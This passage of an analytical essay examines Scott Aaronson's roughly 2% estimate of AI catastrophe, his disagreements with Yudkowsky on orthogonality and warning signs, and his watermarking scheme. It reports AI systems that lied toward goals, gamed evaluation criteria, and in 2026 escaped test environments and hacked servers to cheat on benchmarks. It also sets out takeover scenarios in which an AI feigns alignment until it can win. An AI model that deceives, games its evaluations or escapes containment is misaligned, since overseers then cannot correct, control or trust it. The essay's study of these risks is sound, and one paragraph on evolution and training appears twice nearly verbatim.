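It was a joke, and he published it nine months after the estimate it supposedly explains. But people do form opinions by finding a position between two groups they respect, which is sensible when they have little evidence of their own. An estimate formed this way reflects the views of Aaronson's friends more than evidence about AI. He had warned in March that any answer might rest on other subjective probabilities, "terminating at made-up numbers with no further justification". In April 2023 he told Filan in an interview that he was not a very good prognosticator. In *AI safety*, Aaronson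 described that interview as probably closer to his current views than anything else he had said or written.

### Staking everything

The best-known objection to the Faust parameter, from the blogger Scott Alexander, concerns the willingness to gamble and would apply even if the 2% were accurate. In *Should GPT exist?* Aaronson compared opponents of AI to the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote that those activists were certain they were saving the world, but left the world dependent on fossil fuels by making nuclear power so expensive. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (March 2023), Alexander agreed that technology is generally a great bet, but replied that nobody should stake everything on one bet, however good, and that building a technology that could destroy the world means doing that.

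The title refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favorable bet that can be repeated. If the bet doubles the stake with probability *p* and otherwise loses it, the rule is to stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of one's money, so a gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% each time. Staking everything gives a higher average return, 20% per round, which makes the average result after ten rounds about six times the starting sum. But the gambler then has a 0.6% chance of winning every round and holding 1,024 times the starting sum, and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

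If a civilization repeatedly accepts bargains that each carry a 2% chance of extinction, its chance of surviving *n* of them is 0.98ⁿ. That is about 50% after 34 bargains and 13% after 100. Each bargain can look worthwhile by itself, but a civilization that keeps accepting them will almost certainly go extinct.

This is a good reason not to accept a 2% risk for every wonderful discovery, but it applies less clearly to what Aaronson proposed. His Faust parameter is for a risk that would provide all the answers at once, so nobody would need to take it again. His March estimate also covered the whole AI race, so it would be a mistake to add another 2% for each new model. If 34 generations of models together carried a 2% risk, each would carry about 0.06%. The objection applies if people keep finding new reasons to take one more such risk, which they may well do.

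Taken literally, the Kelly criterion is also too strict. It amounts to valuing each doubling of one's money equally, which makes losing everything infinitely bad. It would therefore rule out a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as firmly as a one-in-two chance. And if Aaronson is right that the century's other dangers carry a risk well above 2%, humanity cannot avoid gambling by declining to build AI, because it would then face those dangers without AI.

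Aaronson did not address the Kelly argument in the comments under his March post. His reply there to Bouely about his children comes closest to answering it, because he treats going without the knowledge as a risk too.

### Other people's numbers

In the December 2023 post, Aaronson wrote that "doomers" gave probabilities of AI catastrophe ranging from 10% to 95%. He invited readers to give their own figures and explain what they meant. Ernie Davis, the friend he had the Olympiad bet with, put the chance that AI would be the primary driver of some apocalyptic scenario within 200 years at less than 1%. Davis had just recalled predicting in about 1988, with perfect confidence, that nothing like YouTube would ever exist, and he added that his predictions clearly weren't worth much.

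The most widely reported recent figure comes from Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him as saying in early September that "AI could kill all humans" and that the chance of this within the next decade was above 10%.

| Source and date | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, February 2023 | up to 2% | Existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers (a tolerance) | None given |
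| Aaronson, March 2023 | about 2% | AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction | None given |
| Aaronson, December 2023 | about 2% | A scenario like the paperclip maximizer | None given |
| Aaronson, December 2023 | "much higher" | Existential catastrophe with AI causally involved | None given |
| "Doomers", according to Aaronson, December 2023 | 10–95% | Superintelligent AI destroys all humans | None given |
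| Davis, December 2023 | below 1% | AI is the primary driver of an apocalyptic scenario | 200 years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

Davis's 1% covers 200 years, while Hubinger's figure, about ten times as high, covers a decade. If the risk were constant over time, Davis's estimate would be about 0.05% per decade, and Hubinger's would be some 200 times as high. This comparison is rough, because the risk surely isn't constant and Hubinger may well expect most of it to fall in the next few years. Shendruk restates Hubinger's decade as "by 2030", which shortens it to about four years and makes the claim considerably more alarming.

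Shendruk mainly objects that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim with no data behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, similarly asks why anyone faced with so many complications wouldn't "just make up a number". Aaronson more or less admitted to doing this, so the criticism of his precision is fair. But "unlikely" would have told his readers less. Stating 2% gave them a specific figure to dispute, and the dispute led him to say which catastrophe he meant.

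Even 2% is not a reassuring probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) considers only extinction caused by AI and calculates that lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, a 2% risk amounts to more than 160 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Gowers was unsure how worried to be, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes were so high.

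Aaronson seems to have published no probability of AI catastrophe since December 2023. In September 2026 he wrote that the wonders and terrors of AI were already here, but in that passage he gave no odds on how they would end. In November he hoped for "a world that my children and I will be glad to inhabit". His 2% estimate may not reflect his current view, since he made it before nearly all the advances that convinced him the Singularity had begun.

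### From 97% to 95% to 96%

Aaronson did revise his confidence that P ≠ NP that autumn. In the post about drinking wine in his kitchen, he wrote that he had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that any method for solving certain logic puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim and could still be true, but experts had believed both for similar reasons. When AI then proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the physicist Daniel Harlow asked whether this raised Aaronson's confidence again. Aaronson said he was back up to 96%.

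These numbers are subjective too, and nobody could justify choosing 96% over 94%. But here everyone means the same thing by P ≠ NP, and it is already either true or false, regardless of what people do or how long they wait. Aaronson could also name the theorem behind each change and say whether it raised or lowered his confidence. The first lowered his odds on P ≠ NP from about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1, as if that result were 1.7 times as likely in a world where P = NP as in one where P ≠ NP. The second raised his odds to 24 to 1.

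For AI catastrophe, Aaronson would first have to choose one of the events in the table. Even then, it isn't obvious whether a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis should raise or lower his probability. The proof makes superintelligence look closer, which raises the risk if superintelligence is dangerous. But it also makes AI look more able to help with the other dangers that he had long thought more likely to end civilization.

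## Why Aaronson's estimate was lower than Yudkowsky's

Yudkowsky thinks an AI catastrophe is close to certain unless people stop building more powerful systems. He and Nate Soares made the case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aaronson wrote a 2025 blog post about the book, with the same title, and said in the comments that they claim everyone dies by default if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, and that the chance of avoiding this is negligible.

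Yudkowsky reasons roughly as follows. Nothing in physics makes the human brain the limit of intelligence, so people can probably build something far more intelligent. Its intelligence would not make it share human goals. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, and testing can't reliably show whether they have succeeded, because an AI with other goals would have good reason to behave well for as long as people could switch it off. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and factories (AI researchers call this instrumental convergence), so the AI would compete with humans for them. Once it could defeat humanity, it would stop pretending to share human goals, and people would have no chance to try again.

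Aaronson agreed that superhuman intelligence was possible. He told Filan that human intelligence had been limited by mundane things, such as the brain's energy supply and the width of the birth canal. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, arguing that humans can already explain anything, so no mind can be superhuman in any important sense. When a reader raised this with the mathematician Olle Häggström, he replied in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022) that by the same reasoning he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. Aaronson's own point from 2008, that a person could follow a faster mind by replaying it in slow motion, has a similar weakness, because the game may end before the person finishes the replay.

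Aaronson doubted that the AI people actually build would have goals so unrelated to human ones, and that it could hide them until it was able to win.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" literally means at right angles, and here it means that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson wrote that he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered science and philosophy but care mostly about heroin. But he thought it normally took some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much.

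Aaronson wrote that anyone who thinks intelligence and values are independent in practice should prefer ignorance for everyone who doesn't share their values, because knowledge only makes such people better at getting what they want. But he thought education had also improved what people want, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He admitted exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, who he wished had never learned to build nuclear weapons. He narrowed the claim in the comments, writing that in his experience kindliness had nothing to do with education or intelligence, but the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations was correlated with both.

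His largest example was the Second World War, which he called a civilization-scale test of the thesis. He considered the Nazi professors mostly mediocrities, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies had Szilard, von Neumann, Fermi, Turing and many more. He thought the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted better minds.

Tom Bouely, who had objected to the Faust parameter, answered with a list of brilliant people who served bad causes. Fritz Haber turned chlorine into a weapon for the German army in the First World War. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made important contributions to statistics and championed eugenics. Nazi engineers used concentration-camp prisoners to build the rockets that fell on Britain. Aaronson replied that the good guys had better scientists. Another commenter, Noah, pointed out that the Red Army did most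 of the fighting against Germany and served a dictator who had purged intellectuals on an enormous scale.

The war is poor evidence for Aaronson's claim. Many of the scientists he named were Jewish or had Jewish families and left Europe because the Nazis were persecuting them, so their leaving hardly bears on whether intelligence improves people's goals. Germany also had some of the best universities in the world before 1933, which counts against the idea that education prevents atrocities.

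Under the same post, Yudkowsky made the more basic objection that all of Aaronson's evidence came from humans, who share most of their emotions and, in recent times, much of their culture. Education might push human minds in similar directions without doing the same to an alien mind. He claimed that reflection has "multiple fixpoints", meaning that a mind could still endorse any of several different sets of values after thinking them through. Reflection may make a humane person more humane, but it may only make a paperclip maximizer more consistent about paperclips. Yudkowsky did not claim that a paperclip maximizer would never examine its own goals.

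Aaronson answered that he had never denied such a machine could exist. He was talking about the minds people were likely to design, which he expected to resemble GPT more than a single-minded maximizer. He thought they would learn about the world and about what they ought to do in it "as part of the same package". He had asked in the post whether ChatGPT's goal was to be friendly and helpful, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), both, or neither, and had found no single answer.

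Aaronson defended relying on evidence from humans by asking where else his evidence could come from, when he was only introspecting and blogging. He was "a few orders of magnitude more pessimistic" than Yudkowsky about learning anything about future AI that way. This is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky's method, but it counts equally against taking comfort from the history of human education.

By this point the two disagreed about what training is likely to produce, not about what is possible. A commenter named Christopher argued that the chess program Stockfish will never behave morally, however strong it gets, while ChatGPT more or less does because its makers trained it to. On this view, greater intelligence should only make ChatGPT better at whatever its training actually rewarded. If Christopher is right, Aaronson's hope depends on people training AI well, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody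 knows how to do.

Two other commenters, Darian in 2023 and Luke in 2025, thought celibacy counted against the orthogonality thesis because it goes against the biological goals that evolution gave humans. Celibacy is a better example for Yudkowsky's side, because evolution selected for reproduction over billions of years and still produced minds that often want something else. Training might similarly produce an AI with goals its makers never intended.

 

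Evolution selected for reproduction over billions of years, yet it produced minds that often want other things. Training might similarly produce an AI with goals its makers didn't intend.

Aaronson also gave a reason that he called an emotional answer to an emotional question. The fear of an alien that people must shackle or destroy because it is so smart reminded him of school bullies, Mao, Pol Pot, and antisemites through the ages. Opposing such people had been the "North Star" of his life. The commenter dankane replied that declining to build an AI is more like deciding not to have children than like bullying a clever child. Aaronson agreed that preventing nerds from existing was less bad than bullying them, but still thought it was bad.

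### Orthodox and Reform alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), Aaronson borrowed the names of branches of Judaism, joking that if alignment was a religion, it was now large enough to have a Reform branch beside the Orthodox one of Yudkowsky and his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He counted a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies as Reform. He also described the movement's branches in a November 2022 talk to a student club, which he posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, one commenter called the labels "purely harmful" and good only for dividing people.

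Aaronson told Filan that orthodox researchers reason from first principles about what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do. He compared this to theology, the traditional name for reasoning about beings far wiser than oneself, and did not mean it as an insult. He thought a science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory to show researchers when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory decades before it had interesting experiments, and deep learning had experiments but hardly any theory. Alignment had neither until language models gave researchers something to test. In a 2023 talk, also called *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson advised people to start wherever they could make progress, whatever they were worried about.

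He followed his own advice at OpenAI by designing a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as GPT's. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. Aaronson's scheme uses a secret key to give each token, in its context, a random-looking number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and picks the token with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ). The model still chooses token *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, so nobody without the key can tell watermarked text from ordinary output. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers for a finished text and add up log(1/(1 − *r*)) over its tokens. The sum tends to be higher for watermarked text.

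Aaronson proved that the number of tokens this takes grows in proportion to log(1/α)/δ², where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. If the average entropy is halved, detection takes about four times as many tokens.

Catching students who cheat is much less than controlling a superintelligence. Aaronson returned to his comparison with P versus NP, where researchers have at least solved many of the problems that any solution would require them to solve first. He added that if no path led from today's models to truly dangerous AI, there might be less to worry about. That holds only if nobody reaches dangerous AI by another path.

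Aaronson and Yudkowsky differed most over whether there would be warnings. Aaronson expected AI to learn to deceive gradually, as it had learned everything else, so people would notice clumsy attempts long before it became brilliant at it. He told Filan that GPT, when asked for a sorting program that would secretly treat the number five differently, wrote code with a condition called "not five". Aaronson thought this put its skill at deception on a preschooler's level. Boaz Barak argued similarly in a comment on the March 2023 post that there was no chance of AI deceiving people perfectly, because image classifiers still made embarrassing mistakes more than a decade after their breakthrough.

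Aaronson compared AI development to using an old shower that can go from freezing to scalding, where people have to turn the handle far enough to feel some heat and then slow down. He acknowledged that harmless-looking tools would not reassure Yudkowsky, since they might be biding their time, but he wanted evidence of that before worrying more. He conceded that some abilities had appeared abruptly when models reached a certain size, and that nobody could prove a dangerous one would not arrive the same way. He said that if AI did jump from harmless to secretly plotting, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed.

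Aaronson told Filan that he found the gradual scenario both more plausible and more productive to work on. Only its plausibility is relevant to the size of the risk. If nobody can do anything about a sudden takeover, a scientist may sensibly work on something else, but that does not make the takeover less likely.

### Other dangers, and the less worried side

Aaronson described AI as part of a "stew of worries" that also included drought, authoritarianism, nuclear war and pandemics worse than COVID. He told Filan that these dangers make one another worse. For example, the United States had restricted chip sales to China partly because of AI, and this might make China more aggressive toward Taiwan. The other dangers are a reason to want AI's help and to doubt that any single cause will determine how the century goes. But they are not evidence that AI is safe, and rival governments racing each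 other are likely to be less careful with it.

Hanson, who in 2008 had thought Aaronson too dismissive of AI, was now among the less worried. In March 2023 Aaronson recommended a post in which Hanson reached some of the same conclusions he had, and called him "my fellow moderate". Later that year the two recorded an hour-long podcast about possible futures other than Yudkowsky's, which Aaronson posted as *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*.

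In the comments there, Aaronson defended Yudkowsky against a reader called ExPhysProf, who argued that nobody had offered real evidence of an AI catastrophe, so its probability was effectively zero, and that stopping AI might remove civilization's last hope against climate change. Aaronson agreed that there were enormous risks on both sides, but replied that people can always claim to have "no evidence" if they count only cases similar enough to the new one. Skeptics of human flight, for example, had dismissed birds as too different to matter. He added that more intelligent species, including humans, had displaced less intelligent ones before, and that the lack of a precedent for extinction by AI proved little because it could happen at most once.

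In the same thread, he wrote that Yudkowsky might be overconfident, arrogant and even unhelpful to his own cause, but still deserve "eternal credit" for realizing the importance of alignment decades before most people.

### Recommending the book

By May 2025 Aaronson was much closer to Yudkowsky on what to do about AI. AI systems had lied in pursuit of a goal and gamed the criteria used to judge them, and companies had dropped safety commitments as they raced one another. Aaronson wanted everyone who cared about the future to read Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought even readers who agreed with only a quarter of it would want governments to be more cautious.

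Aaronson was still "not nearly as confident" of doom as Yudkowsky and Soares were. He didn't know whether an AI's goals were independent of its abilities in the way that would matter in practice. He also balked at the part of their book in which an AI builds robot factories and then releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the earth's surface within hours or days. He suspected there were practical bottlenecks they had not fully accounted for.

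A commenter named Uspring shared this doubt, arguing that thinking can't replace experiments because exact quantum calculations require exponentially more computation as the system grows. Another commenter, wb, replied in effect that an AI would not need nanotechnology, since factories already produce drones and other weapons. Bottlenecks might therefore slow a takeover without preventing it. A takeover that lasted years would give people time to respond if they noticed it.

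The mathematical physicist John Baez joked that the book would not have sold as *If Anyone Builds It, There's a Nonnegligible Chance That Everyone Dies*. Aaronson answered, "You or I could write that book!" The joke title fairly states Aaronson's position, and a nonnegligible chance that everyone dies is enough to justify a good deal of caution.

Aaronson supported regulation on those grounds. In 2008 he had asked Yudkowsky's followers what exactly they wanted him to do, and he still thought it had been a good question at the time. He suggested that Yudkowsky's warnings had helped to inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. By 2025 he could point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed, as an answer to his question. It would have required companies to disclose safety plans, protect whistleblowers and guard their most expensive models against theft, and made them liable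 for damage those models caused. A commenter, Nick Drozd, objected that Aaronson himself had called the bill mild and basically irrelevant to the fears of people like Yudkowsky. Aaronson replied that it would have been only a first step. Someone who believed the book's actual title would want nobody to build superintelligent AI at all.

Aaronson was about to debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares at LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers in Berkeley. He told a commenter that he was skeptical of the thesis's strong forms but did not think the answer was obvious. Readers asked for a video or an account of the debate, but he gave neither in the thread. In February 2026, he invited people in Austin to a talk and Q&A by Soares about the book at Aaronson's university (Aaronson, 2026).

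Another of his comments in May 2025 weakens his old argument from education. He wrote that an AI more powerful than any human would plausibly need to be more moral than any human too, and that one with average human morality seemed "pretty terrifying". So even if knowledge improved an AI's goals as much as it has improved people's, the result might not be good enough.

### Which reasons survive 2026

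In 2023 Filan asked Aaronson what would move him toward Yudkowsky's camp. Aaronson said he would be more scared once an AI deceived humans for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. He also wanted a scale on which people could recognize superhuman performance and agree beforehand what level was dangerous. His best candidate was open mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, P versus NP and those for which Paul Erdős had offered money. If the trend was toward the dangerous level, he said, it would be time to "slam the brakes", and he could clearly imagine becoming a doomer himself.

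These are better tests than the warning signs he listed in September 2026, because he named them in advance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved a number of Erdős's problems by May 2026, and Anthropic's models proved the Riemann Hypothesis that November. But nobody had agreed on what level of ability would be dangerous, and Aaronson had pointed out in the same interview that computers had been superhuman at chess for a quarter of a century without alarming anyone.

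AI agents also broke out of their test environments and hacked into servers in 2026. Aaronson noted that August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that they had so far done so to cheat on benchmarks and not for strange goals of their own. By that reading, his condition about an AI's own purposes had not been met. Still, an agent that cheats to get a high score is pursuing what its makers measured at the expense of what they wanted, and Yudkowsky expects the same failure on a larger scale.

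Of Aaronson's reasons, the expectation of warnings has been the most accurate forecast, since deception and hacking did appear in milder forms before any catastrophe. It has been weaker as a reason for a low estimate, because warnings only help if people act on them. In 2025 he thought the world was moving in exactly the wrong direction, and in August 2026 he was still hoping that it would take the latest warning more seriously than earlier ones. He had also told Filan that he would worry less if AI remained a tool like Microsoft Excel, but companies have built agents instead.

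The events of 2026 did not settle the dispute over orthogonality, since a mathematical proof isn't evidence of what its author wants. But Aaronson no longer seemed to count on intelligence to make AI kind. In May 2026 he addressed Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research into the inner workings of its models, and hoped that Olah would understand such minds "well enough to cause them to be nice". The year's events also did not resolve his doubt about nanotechnology, because proving theorems doesn't require building anything.

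Aaronson's September 2026 concession to Yudkowsky about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes does not imply that he now thinks doom is likely. He had already said much the same in 2023, within months of putting the risk of extinction at 2%. In August 2026 he doubted that this was "literally our last year alive". In September he wrote that the future would depend on how far people succeed in directing AI toward human flourishing, whereas Yudkowsky expects them to fail unless they stop developing it.
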